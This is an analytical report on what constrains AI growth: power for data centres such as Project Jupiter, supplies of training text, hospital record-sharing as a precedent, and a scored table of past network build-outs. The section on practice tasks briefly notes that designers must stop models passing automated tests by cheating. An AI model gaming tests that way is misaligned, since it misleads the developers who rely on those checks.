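A minor component can delay a whole site. Manufacturers quote delivery times of three to five years for one kind of bushing, an insulated fitting that large transformers need. Hitachi Energy announced a transformer plant in Virginia in September 2025 but doesn't expect to open it until 2028.

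Developers can do much of this work at the same time, so the slowest item sets the opening date. If a building takes 15 months and the turbines take three years, the developer has to order the turbines 21 months before starting construction. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10 to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue. For a one-gigawatt plant costing $1.7 billion, that is $170 million to $255 million, which a small developer without a customer would struggle to raise.

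### Who pays

Insull had to persuade streetcar companies to buy his daytime power, but the largest builders of AI data centres do not need to find an anchor customer. They use the computing themselves or rent it to existing clients. Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025.

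By late October these four companies and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. The capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, grew faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, mainly because newer chips suit that work better. Epoch AI expects this pace to slow.

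Power is a small part of what these companies pay. Martos, in the Global Energy Monitor report *U.S. gas power proposals tied to data centers nearly double*, puts the cost of 378 gigawatts of planned American gas plants at $647 billion, or about $1.7 billion a gigawatt. The developers of a 2.45-gigawatt campus in New Mexico have talked of investing up to $165 billion, or about $67 billion a gigawatt, which presumably includes the chips. On those figures, the power plant is about 2.5% of the campus's cost, or 5% if the campus costs half as much.

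Waiting for electricity can cost far more than buying expensive power. Suppose a one-gigawatt site has $35 billion of chips that lose their value evenly over five years. If the chips arrive a year before the electricity, the owner loses $7 billion, about four times the cost of the site's power plant. AI companies therefore have good reason to pay heavily for power that comes early, even if it is generated inefficiently.

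### Nebius in New Jersey

Nebius, a company that rents out AI computing, announced a 300-megawatt campus in New Jersey in March 2025. Its developer, DataOne, had never built a data centre in the United States but planned to finish the first 50-megawatt phase in four months by using factory-made parts. The dates below come from the companies' statements and from satellite images that SemiAnalysis collected.

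| Capacity | Company's target in March 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First 25 megawatts | July 2025 | About October 2025 |
| First 50 megawatts | September 2025 | January or February 2026 |
| 100 megawatts | End of 2025 | About 25 megawatts running in mid-December |

A DataOne executive acknowledged that late deliveries from suppliers caused a two-month delay. The outer shell went up quickly, but installing the electrical and cooling equipment took much longer. In September the executive said the whole 50-megawatt building was about to be ready, but a satellite image from 15 December showed workers still installing the chillers for its second half.

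The first phase took ten or eleven months instead of four, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still consider very fast for the industry. In June 2026 they wrote that delays at the site were continuing.

Core Scientific, a former bitcoin miner, promised to deliver 250 megawatts to the cloud company CoreWeave by the end of 2025, partly from a site in Denton, Texas. October images showed several Denton buildings without chillers, and SemiAnalysis correctly predicted that the company would miss the date. Core Scientific blamed the delay on permits, bad weather and a redesign to suit a new generation of chips. Experienced companies miss dates less often because they allow for such problems.

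### Oracle's campus in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, in Doña Ana County near the Mexican border, will have four data centres. Stack Infrastructure and BorderPlex Digital Assets are developing it, Oracle will lease it for 18 years, and OpenAI will use it, according to *Stargate Project Jupiter*, a profile by Cleanview, a firm that tracks energy projects. The Albuquerque Journal's *Oracle doubles Project Jupiter job projections* reports that construction began in September 2025, after the county approved a $165 billion bond for the project.

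The developers planned to generate all the power on site and stay off the grid. A 2025 state law exempted such plants until 2035 from a rule that half of electricity must be renewable by 2030. They still needed an air permit and a gas pipeline.

A plant that could emit 250 tons or more of nitrogen oxides a year needs a stricter permit. The developers split their gas turbines into two plants and asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons. State officials calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons, and thought the proposed limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the officials postponed their decision from April to July.

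On 27 April the companies gave up the turbines and chose fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which make electricity from natural gas without burning it. They withdrew their applications and filed a new one. Oracle's *New Mexico Environment Department Letter* (2026) estimates that the change will cut nitrogen oxides by about 92% and carbon dioxide by 21%.

Fuel cells need the same pipeline the turbines would have needed. It is about 17 miles long and costs $60 million, less than 0.05% of the planned investment. The federal Bureau of Land Management fast-tracked its review of a 16-mile portion, according to Kiowa County Press' *BLM fast-tracks ‘Green Chile’ pipeline construction review*. But the route also crosses state trust land, and the state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused permission in March and again in July. She wrote that the pipeline would bring "no significant benefits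 for state lands" and would put an extreme burden on the state's water and other resources, The Next Web's *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (2026) reports. Like Shizuoka Prefecture with the maglev, she could hold up the whole project over a short stretch of the route.

In May the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate pipelines, opened a full review instead of the quicker process the company had requested. Approval could let the company override the commissioner, because the US Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that pipeline companies with a federal certificate can take state-owned land.

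The companies and outside analysts disagree about when the campus will have power.

| Source of the date | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Developers' original schedule | Operations in late 2026 |
| Oracle, June 2026 | Delivery to its customer in the first half of 2027 |
| Cleanview | First buildings in mid-2027 at the earliest |
| SemiAnalysis, June 2026 | First power in 2029 |
| Pipeline company, August 2026 | Pipeline in service on 1 February 2027, instead of 15 August 2026 |

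After the pipeline company announced its new date, Oracle said the project "remains on schedule", according to KANW's *Proposed gas pipeline for Project Jupiter data center delayed to 2027* (2026).

Project Jupiter's air permit in New Mexico has also been slow. At the developer's request, the hearing officer moved the public hearing to an earlier date so that the state could decide by its 23 November deadline (Bowling 2026, *Contested New Mexico hearing officer for Project Jupiter air quality permit hearing*). Opponents said this left them too little time to prepare. In late August the state Supreme Court paused the process, and the hearing officer stepped down the next day. The court lifted the pause on 17 September (Salas 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). At the end of October the Environment Department and the new hearing officer would still not say whether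 the timetable was realistic (Searchlight New Mexico 2026, *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit*).

Oracle's date is possible only if the permit and the pipeline both arrive within a few months, so a later opening looks more likely. The SemiAnalysis date may be too pessimistic if federal approval comes quickly. Construction has continued, with more than 2,700 people working on the site by the end of July, according to *Project Jupiter*, an Oracle executive's blog post (Pitcock, 2026). The buildings could be ready before they have electricity.

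Crusoe, which is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, had the first 200 megawatts running 15 months after breaking ground. At another Oracle and OpenAI campus, in New Mexico, workers were still laying foundations seven months after construction began.

### Going round the grid

Developers had announced more than 100 gigawatts of behind-the-meter gas power for American data centres by October 2026, up from about 90 in June, according to *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW* (Thomas, 2026). Operating capacity nearly doubled in those four months, and capacity under construction roughly quadrupled. One of the largest plants now running is a set of gas engines in West Jordan, Utah, which began operating with almost no press coverage.

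Most of the announced capacity is still only planned. In August, Martos, using a different count, found 189 gigawatts of gas plants in development to supply data centres directly. Construction had started on 16.9 gigawatts, about 9%.

Turbine supply is one reason the share is so low. Wood Mackenzie put global orders at 110 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and manufacturing capacity at 60 to 70 gigawatts. By July 2026, GE Vernova had a backlog of 116 gigawatts and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Prices have risen by about half (Ehsan 2026, *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%*). The main manufacturers are expanding, and Italy's Ansaldo Energia has returned to the American market (Patel 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*).

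Developers have found substitutes:

- Reciprocating engines, which work like very large car engines
- Smaller turbines derived from aircraft engines
- Used turbines
- Mobile generators on lorries
- Fuel cells

The substitutes are also in limited supply. In spring 2026, Bloom could make one gigawatt of fuel cells a year and planned to reach two by the end of the year. Project Jupiter alone would need up to 2.45 gigawatts.

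On-site gas also emits a lot of carbon dioxide. D'Ammassa (2026), in *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park*, gives the New Mexico campus's projected greenhouse gas emissions as 10.1 million tons a year, twice those of Albuquerque. Willis (2026), in *Oracle's renewable energy plan raises questions over Project Jupiter emissions, local benefits*, gives 8.8 million. At the lower figure, a plant running at 2.45 gigawatts all year would emit about 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour, roughly the same as an efficient gas power station. Fuel cells therefore reduce local air pollution much more than they reduce carbon dioxide emissions. If all 100 gigawatts ran constantly with the same emissions per megawatt-hour, they would emit about 360 million tons a year, around 7% of current American carbon dioxide emissions.

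The New Mexico developers have promised a gigawatt of renewable capacity by 2032. Solar and wind farms typically average about 30% of their maximum output, so this would supply about an eighth of the power the campus could use. Willis reports that the campus might not get any of it.

### Local opposition and the industry's reply

The number of groups opposing data centres rose from 396 at the end of 2025 to 833 three months later, according to the research firm Data Center Watch. Some formed after only a rumour of a project. The firm also counted at least 75 projects, together worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026 (described in Rogelberg 2026, *Data center hate is snowballing*). In a poll by Heatmap Pro, seven in ten Americans opposed data centres near their homes.

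People object to data centres partly because of electricity bills. A utility that builds lines and power plants for a data centre may spread the cost over all its customers, and the extra demand also raises the wholesale price. Studies that Rogelberg cites forecast that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6 to 29% by 2030. Opponents also worry about water for cooling, exhaust from generators, noise, property values and secrecy.

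Oracle has responded to many of these points. It says it will pay all the energy costs of the New Mexico campus so that residents' rates do not rise. It also says the cooling liquid will circulate in sealed pipes and come from wells that will not supply drinking water. The project's backers have also promised the county $360 million for schools and services, $50 million for local water systems, 4,000 construction jobs and 1,500 permanent ones. At a public meeting in July, construction workers who supported the project clashed with residents who opposed it, Searchlight New Mexico reports.

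By paying for its own power plant, the campus protects other customers from the cost of new wires. But it would use about 0.4% of the gas produced in the lower 48 states, and many such plants together could raise the prices those customers pay for gas and for electricity made from it.

About a dozen states have considered a moratorium, a temporary ban on new permits. New York's legislature passed a one-year pause for large data centres, Maine's governor vetoed a ban, and Oklahoma's attempt failed. Knuhtsen and colleagues think moratoria have little effect on near-term construction. Maine had less than five megawatts planned, and the four Indiana counties they name as having passed bans had no data centres. They also argue that most cancelled projects had neither equipment on order nor a grid agreement. Developers often withdraw before a vote and apply where approval is more likely.

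Opposition therefore more often makes a well-funded project relocate than ends it. Relocating is little help to a company that has already started building and needs one particular pipeline. It will also become harder as bans spread from places without data centres to large states such as New York.

### Whether power will limit AI

The argument that power is the limit rests on long lead times. Factories need two or three years to expand, and the best-known grids are full. Currence estimated in July that 30 to 50% of the large data-centre capacity due in 2026 would be late and named electricity as a primary obstacle.

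SemiAnalysis disputes this, saying such estimates treat speculative announcements as firm plans. It says that over six months it changed its own forecast for the end of 2026 by about 1% for the largest companies' own sites and by less than 5% for rented ones. Both firms sell forecasts, and SemiAnalysis does not publish its full method.

AI companies can build where power is available because most AI work can run far from its users, whereas the electric cooperatives had to run wires to the farms. AI companies can also outbid other buyers for scarce equipment. Some now buy transformers from Chinese manufacturers, and Meta is paying for the construction and operation of its own power plant through the utility Entergy.

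Better chips also need less power per unit of computing. If the computing capacity of new chips grows 2.5-fold in a year and the electricity needed per unit of computing falls 30%, the new chips need about 1.75 times as much power as the previous year's. Factories and grids would still struggle to match that growth for long.

The evidence so far suggests that difficulty getting power delays particular sites and raises their cost but does not stop total growth. The main uncertainty is how far the substitutes can grow. Engines and used turbines have filled a gap of tens of gigawatts at most. If the industry needs hundreds, it will depend much more on new turbines, pipelines and grid connections.

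### If demand or finance fails

Companies also risk building too much. The Next Web reports that spending on AI infrastructure has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than their businesses bring in. Investors worry about Oracle, which is borrowing heavily. If OpenAI could not pay for the New Mexico campus, Oracle would still owe rent on an 18-year lease.

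Much of an AI site would lose its value sooner than the trenches dug during the long-distance fibre boom. In the earlier example, the owner's $35 billion of chips would lose $21 billion in value if demand arrived three years late. The building and its power supply would last, but a power plant with no grid connection could not sell its electricity elsewhere.

Turbine manufacturers say they are protected from cancellations for now. SemiAnalysis argues that with a queue of three or four years, a cancelled order goes to the next buyer. *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035* (Penrod, 2026) reports that Siemens Energy's executives expect high turbine demand to last until 2035 and say it comes from many industries. This protection works if a few buyers drop out, but it would be much weaker if the largest AI companies cut their spending together. American turbine orders also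 boomed around 2000 and collapsed within a few years.

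## Data that AI needs, for training and for use

AI needs data as well as chips and electricity. To train a model, a developer needs a large stock of text, images and practice tasks with checkable answers. A company that uses the finished model at work has to give it the records a job depends on, such as a customer's orders or a patient's test results. The model needs permission to see those records and a way to access and read them.

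### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, forecast when developers would run out of public text worth training on, and revised the forecast in 2024. They measured text in tokens, the word fragments that models process, each about 0.8 of an English word. The table gives the steps of the revised estimate.

| Step | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Web pages in Google's index | 250 billion |
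| Plain text on an average page | 7,000 bytes |
| Bytes per token | 4 |
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens |
| Share good enough to train on | 10 to 40% |
| Gain from training on the same text repeatedly | Up to 5 times |

Multiplying the central figures in the first three rows gives about 440 trillion tokens. The estimate of 510 trillion is the median of a simulation that allowed for wide uncertainty in each figure. If a fifth of the 510 trillion tokens are usable and repetition triples their value, the effective stock is about 306 trillion tokens. Epoch AI, where the forecasters worked, estimates about 300 trillion, with a range from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

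Training sets had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that growth rate, the largest sets would reach 36 trillion tokens in 2025, 86 trillion in 2026, 207 trillion in 2027 and about 500 trillion in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to exhaust the stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, most likely in 2028.

Finding more text would delay a shortage only briefly, because demand more than doubles every year. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that adding social media posts and private messages could bring the raw stock to about 3,000 trillion tokens, but this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half and gravely violate users' privacy. Paying people to write is even less practical, since 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

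### What developers did as the limit approached

In 2022 the forecasters expected high-quality text to run out by 2026, according to Fortune (2024). They moved the date after developers learned to make better use of the text they had. The training-set sizes that developers have published since then fit the revised trend. In April 2025 Meta reported about 40 trillion tokens for its Llama 4 Scout model and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for Qwen3. The leading American companies keep their figures secret, so outsiders can't tell how much of the stock of text those companies had used by December 2026.

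Some developers also pay to license training data. Google agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit a reported $60 million a year, and OpenAI's deal with the publisher News Corp could be worth more than $250 million over five years. These deals add little text compared with the whole web, so the buyers probably want recent, well-edited material and protection from lawsuits more than volume.

Synthetic data, which models write, can add far more. Villalobos and colleagues noted that OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion words a day in 2024. Alibaba used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of the tokens in Qwen3's training set, and another model to extract trillions more from scanned documents. But models trained repeatedly on their own output may drift away from how people write. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) adds that nobody can reliably check the quality of synthetic text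 on open-ended subjects, and that it lacks the variety of human language.

In mathematics and programming, where developers can check answers, they increasingly train models on purpose-built practice tasks. A task might give the model a broken program and automatic tests. The model attempts it many times, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. One task can produce thousands of useful examples, but someone has to design it and make sure the model can't pass the tests by cheating. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had discussed spending more than $1 billion on such tasks within a year.

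The forecast that public text will run out around 2028 is still plausible, but it is too early to test. Many readers took it to mean that AI progress would stop around then, which the forecasters thought unlikely. In 2023 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated a 10% chance that a lack of data would halt progress. Models kept improving quickly through 2026, most clearly in mathematics and programming, where developers can make practice tasks in bulk.

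### Paying hospitals to keep electronic records

American hospitals' adoption of electronic records is a close precedent for supplying the data AI needs at work. In 2008 only about 9% of hospitals had a basic electronic record system, by a strict definition, and most kept at least part of each patient's history on paper. In 2009 Congress passed the Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health (HITECH) Act, which offered hospitals and doctors $27 billion in incentives to adopt electronic records, according to the hospitals' trade association (AHA, 2017). About $21 billion went to acute care hospitals, according to Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption*.

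In 2011 Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, began paying hospitals to adopt electronic health records. To qualify, a hospital had to install a certified system and show that its staff used it, for example to order drugs. Medicare started from $2 million per hospital and added $200 for each patient discharged between the 1,150th and the 23,000th in a year. It multiplied the total by Medicare's share of the hospital's patients, and paid the full amount in the first year, three-quarters in the second, half in the third and a quarter in the fourth. A hospital with 10,000 discharges and a 40% Medicare share would have received about $1.5 million in the first year and $3.8 million over four years. From 2015 Medicare cut its payments to hospitals that had not complied. By then about 84% of hospitals had at least a basic system.

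Critics argued that hospitals would have bought the systems anyway. Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha, two health researchers, tested this by comparing eligible hospitals with those the law left out, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Fierce Healthcare reports their results as the share of hospitals adopting electronic records each year.

| | Three years before | Five years after | Change |
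|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2% | 14.2% | +11.0 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1% | 3.3% | +3.2 points |

If adoption at eligible hospitals would otherwise have sped up only as much as at ineligible ones, the payments added 7.8 percentage points a year, or about 39 points over five years. Across roughly 4,500 eligible hospitals, that is about 1,750 extra adopters at $12 million each. This probably overstates the programme's effect, because the ineligible psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals had been adopting almost no systems and may have had less use for them.

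An economic study by David Dranove and three colleagues (2015) found a much smaller effect. Using a looser definition of adoption, they found that it rose from 48% of independent hospitals in 2008 to 77% in 2011. They estimated that without the payments it would have reached 67% by 2011 and 77% by 2013. By their estimate, the law brought adoption forward by about two years, at a cost of $48 million for each extra hospital. Their data stop in the first year of payments, so they miss the hospitals that took longer to respond. Both studies found that the payments sped up adoption, and that much of the money went to hospitals that would have bought a system eventually.

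### Sharing the records took longer

Electronic records are very useful to a hospital even if no other hospital has them, because it can use them for its own patients. Sharing records depends on others, and the hospital that sends a record gets little of the benefit. Sending it may even make it easier for the patient to leave for a competitor. HITECH's early rules required little exchange between hospitals.

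ONC, the federal health technology office, counts a hospital as fully sharing if it can send, receive and find outside records and integrate them into its own system. The share doing all four at least sometimes was 23% in 2014, according to HIT Consultant's *US Hospitals Make Strides in Interoperability, But Challenges Remain for Physicians*. It reached 46% in 2018 and 70% in 2023, according to ONC's *Interoperable Exchange of Patient Health Information Among U.S. Hospitals 2023* (2024), but did not rise between 2022 and 2023. Only 43% did all four routinely in 2023, fourteen years after the HITECH Act.

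Even in hospitals that could share data, doctors did not always use what arrived. Fierce Healthcare's *Hospital interoperability push moving from adoption to 'routine' use, ONC says* reports that clinicians used outside data when treating patients at 42% of hospitals, and at 70% of those that shared routinely. Hospitals were much less connected to other kinds of provider. Only 16% sent summaries to most of their nursing homes and similar long-term care providers, and 17% to most of their mental health providers.

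Hospitals in a larger group had an advantage in exchanging records because the group could choose one system for all of them. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 53% of hospitals in a group exchanged records routinely, compared with 22% of independent ones. About four in ten hospitals had to join several exchange networks because the networks did not connect to each other, according to EHRIntelligence's *88% of Hospitals Use Health Data Exchange, ONC Interoperability Report Finds*. The government has since set up a national framework to link the networks.

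Federal privacy law already allowed hospitals to exchange records for treatment, so a lack of legal permission did not cause most of the delay. In 2016 Congress banned "information blocking", meaning unreasonable interference with the exchange of records, but the rule did not take effect until 2021.

### How often data hold firms back

Surveys of businesses disagree about how important data is, largely because they cover different firms. Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office, put the question to firms with at least ten employees that had considered AI but did not use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, puts that group at 11.1% of firms. *AI Adoption Research*, a British government survey by DSIT, covered 3,500 businesses in early 2025, most of which had no plans for AI. *Barriers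 to AI use* (2026) is by Pigment, which sells business-planning software.

| Barrier | EU firms that considered AI, 2025 | British firms, 2025 | American firms (Pigment), early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of skills | 70% | 60% | 35% |
| Unclear law or regulation | 54% | 28% | 24%, including security |
| Cost | 38% | 23% | 41% |
| Data | About 43% | 21% | 40% |
| No use or business case | 18% | 71% | 26% |

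The EU data figure is an estimate for medium-sized and large firms. *Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that 10.3% of all large firms named skills as an obstacle and 6.9% named data, about two-thirds as many. *The real obstacle to AI in European businesses is not the technology* (AI World, 2026) reports that 65% of the large firms that had considered AI named skills. At that ratio, about 44% of them named data. The same method gives 43% for medium-sized firms.

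Firms seem to discover data problems after they have found a use for AI. A shop that can't think of a use for it has no reason to check whether its records are in order. In Britain, 70% of the firms that reported data problems called them significant, rising to 84% among large firms. A building company told DSIT that it had "too many various systems that don't all link together." *Data quality & availability top list of AI adoption barriers*, from the AI, Data & Analytics Network, ranks data first, at 52%, but its survey had only a little over 200 respondents, who worked in business improvement.

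Cette, Nicoletti and Vernerey (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, find that the availability of data became a more significant obstacle in EU countries over time, while cost and legal or privacy concerns became less significant. In Eurostat's survey, however, the share of firms citing privacy rose from 48.8% in 2024 to 52.7% in 2025, though two years of answers are too few to establish a trend.

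Evidence from actual use is rarer. Anthropic examined a million requests that businesses sent to Claude through their own software in August 2025. Across types of task, a 1% longer input went with a 0.38% longer output, so inputs about six times as long went with outputs twice as long. Businesses pay for every token they send, which gives them a reason to send only what the task needs. Anthropic concluded that access to information may limit complex uses more than the model's ability does. Cost mattered little, since a task that cost 10% more had only about 3% less use. These are correlations, and output length is a rough measure of complexity. The sample also leaves out tasks that businesses never attempted because they couldn't assemble the information.

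### Can agents work with messy records?

Many people who build AI agents argue that companies no longer need to tidy their data first. An agent can read a scanned invoice, search a shared drive, and work out that two differently spelled names belong to the same customer. On this view, agents can now do the clean-up that took hospitals years.

Adoption figures partly support the view that businesses can start using AI without first reorganising their records. The share of British businesses with at least ten employees that use AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35% in June 2026, according to the ONS, the national statistics office, and 41% reported no barrier to adopting it. American workers mostly use generative AI for writing, analysing documents and searching for information, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. For much of this work,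 an employee can just give the model a file.

Extensive use of AI is much less common. Only 10% of the British adopters used it extensively. Around 70% of euro-area firms used AI in 2025, but only 7% used it significantly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Data problems are only one possible reason, and a lack of skills ranked first in that survey. But more than seven in ten executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue blamed internal constraints, including data quality, budgets and approvals, for holding back AI's performance, while only 11% blamed the technology, according to PYMNTS (2026).

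Better agents help most with records that are hard to read, and much less with records they don't have permission to open. Suppose a task needs five records, and an agent can read 80% of a company's records and has permission to see 80%. If readability and permission are unrelated, the agent can use 64% of the records, and it can use all five in only 11% of tasks. An agent that could read everything could still use all five in only 33%. Most of the surveys predate the agents of late 2026, so they probably overstate the reading problem today, but they give little reason to think the permission problem has shrunk as fast.

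### Copying is cheap, permission and clean-up are slow

Copying a data set costs almost nothing, whereas a power company has to buy new poles and wire for each town it adds. The right to use the data is the expensive part. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over roughly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 per book. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was legal, so the company could have avoided the claim by buying copies.

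Copying does not make data clean-up cheaper, because each organisation has to correct its own records. One hospital's corrected patient list is no use to another. Companies can buy some data from outside. In interviews, the OECD found that most rely on private suppliers because specific and commercially valuable public data sets are rare.

An owner's refusal to share data also affects training and use differently. A developer that can't license one newspaper for training can license another, whereas Shizuoka Prefecture could delay a whole maglev railway because the line had no other route. The data AI needs in use often has no substitute. For example, only a patient's nursing home has a record of which drugs it gave last week. But a missing record stops only the task that needs it, so a company can start using AI with the records it already controls and add others as their owners agree.

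## Which conditions predicted the outcome

A forecaster could have checked eight conditions before the projects in the earlier sections went ahead. One is how small a project can start and still be useful. Ten farm families could start with one telephone wire, and a company can start using AI with the few records it already controls. Hydrogen cars could not start this small, because a single station is nearly useless to a driver.

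### Fourteen episodes, scored

The eight questions are worded so that a yes always favours building.

- First user: is the first piece worth having before anyone else joins? This is stand-alone value.
- Small start: can a builder open something useful for a small part of the full cost?
- Payer: does one party gain enough to pay for construction, including a likely overrun?
- Upkeep: will income cover the yearly cost of running the network, leaving aside the debt from building it?
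- Weak rival: is whatever people use now much worse?
- Reuse: can the builder use something already installed?
- No veto: can the builder go round anyone who refuses permission?
- Standard: does equipment from different makers work together?

"Part" marks a mixed or doubtful answer. The table leaves out the electric cars of the 1900s, which depended on the same power lines as the cases in the first three rows. It also leaves out the farm telephone loans of 1949, which came after farmers had begun to return to telephone service.

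| Episode | First user | Small start | Payer | Upkeep | Weak rival | Reuse | No veto | Standard | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City power, from 1882 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Built |
| Farm power, before 1935 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Stalled |
| Farm power, from 1935 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built |
| Farm telephones, to 1920 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Yes | No | Built |
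| Farm telephones, 1920–1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Yes | Yes | No | Stalled (shrank) |
| Munich airport maglev | Yes | No | No | Part | No | No | No | No | Stalled |
| Shanghai airport maglev | Yes | No | Yes | Part | Part | No | Yes | No | Built |
| Tokyo–Nagoya maglev | Yes | No | Yes | Part | No | No | No | No | Unfinished, late |
| Long-distance fibre, 1990s | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | Built |
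| Home broadband in towns | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Built |
| Rural broadband, 2020 auction | Yes | Yes | No | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Stalled in part |
| Hydrogen stations, California | No | No | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Stalled (shrank) |
| Electric-car charging, from 2008 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | No | Yes | Yes | Part | Built |
| Better Place battery swapping | Part | No | Part | No | No | No | Yes | No | Stalled (shrank) |

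### Where the scores are open to argument

Farm power met the upkeep condition both before and after 1935, although the utilities called rural service unprofitable. According to the Richmond Fed, the utilities mainly doubted they could recover the cost of building the lines. Once a line existed, the Red Wing families kept paying for power through the Depression.

It is harder to argue that a forecaster could have known about the 1935 change in the payer score. *The IOUs Showed Their Cards Early*, from the electric cooperatives' trade association, NRECA, reports that the utilities told the government in July of that year that a mile of line would cost $1,356, and that an earlier study by Morris Cooke for New York State had gone as low as $300. With three farms to the mile and a 25-year loan at 3%, each farm would have owed $2.16 a month on the utilities' figure and 48 cents on Cooke's. The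 REA's first nine projects came out in between, at $1.50 a month. A forecaster who didn't know which estimate to believe and took the midpoint, $828, would have been close to the cost by 1939. MinnPost (2017) puts that year's cost lower, at $600.

But the forecaster would also have had to guess that the utilities would turn down the loans. According to Asterisk's *How Co-ops Electrified America*, they did so because they were convinced that only well-off city people were profitable customers.

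The two governments backing the Munich line had agreed to pay about three-quarters of its estimated cost, but neither had agreed to cover an overrun, so the line scores no for the payer. Overruns on railways are normal. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) reports that 372 rail projects cost an average of 39% more than their owners expected when they committed to build. An average overrun would have taken the Munich line from €1.85 billion to about €2.6 billion. JR Central, by contrast, has absorbed a much larger overrun.

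Long-distance fibre and Better Place each get "part" because their builders had plenty of money, but it came from investors who had misjudged what they would gain. All the maglev lines get "yes" for the first user, since a passenger between two cities benefits whether or not another maglev exists. The need to finish the whole line first counts against them in the small-start column.

The outcome of the 2020 rural broadband auction is uncertain. Some bidders gave up their share, more than a third of the money in total, but many others are still building. It counts as a stall here.

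### What separated the built from the stalled

The next table leaves out the Tokyo–Nagoya line, whose outcome nobody can judge yet, and counts a condition as met only if it got a full yes. The last row adds public subsidy for comparison.

| Condition | Yes among the 7 built | Yes among the 6 stalled |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | 6 | 1 |
| Upkeep | 4 | 1 |
| Small start | 6 | 3 |
| First user | 7 | 4 |
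| Weak rival | 3 | 1 |
| No veto | 7 | 5 |
| Reuse | 3 | 2 |
| Standard | 3 | 3 |
| Public subsidy | 3 | 3 |

The projects that stalled differ most from those that didn't in whether they had a payer, a party that gained enough to pay and could absorb an overrun. The three that stalled before construction had no such party: farm power before 1935, the Munich line, and the abandoned part of the broadband auction.

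The farm power rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in who paid. The farms, the distances and the older alternatives, such as kerosene lamps, were the same in 1934 and 1937. If Lewis and Severnini's estimates are right, farmers had always stood to gain more than the lines cost, but they couldn't borrow against that gain until they could form cooperatives and get federal loans. So the people who benefit may not be the people with money, and an outsider who connects them can change the outcome.

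Upkeep predicted which networks lasted after they opened. Nine of the networks in the table opened, counting the two telephone rows as one network. Farm telephones, California's hydrogen stations and Better Place later shrank, and all three score no for upkeep. None of the six that lasted scores no. The upkeep question sensibly leaves out construction debt, as the bankrupt fibre companies show. Their buried cables cost little to run, so the next owners kept them going. A hydrogen station that sells too little fuel to pay for its staff, deliveries and repairs would still lose money under a new owner.

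A small start probably helps, and it also makes each permission matter less. The two lines that one refusal could block, in Munich and between Tokyo and Nagoya, could not open until every kilometre was built. The refusal in Japan delayed the project by years but has not ended it, because JR Central kept paying.

Every network that got built was useful to its first user, but so were four of the networks that stalled. This stand-alone value looks close to necessary, though it clearly isn't enough. Having an agreed standard did not predict whether a network got built. City power companies began with incompatible currents and grew anyway, while California's hydrogen stations followed a common fuelling standard and closed.

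### Subsidy, proven technology and targets

Public money, a working prototype and an official goal do not distinguish the networks that got built from those that stalled, though officials and promoters often point to them as signs that a network will appear.

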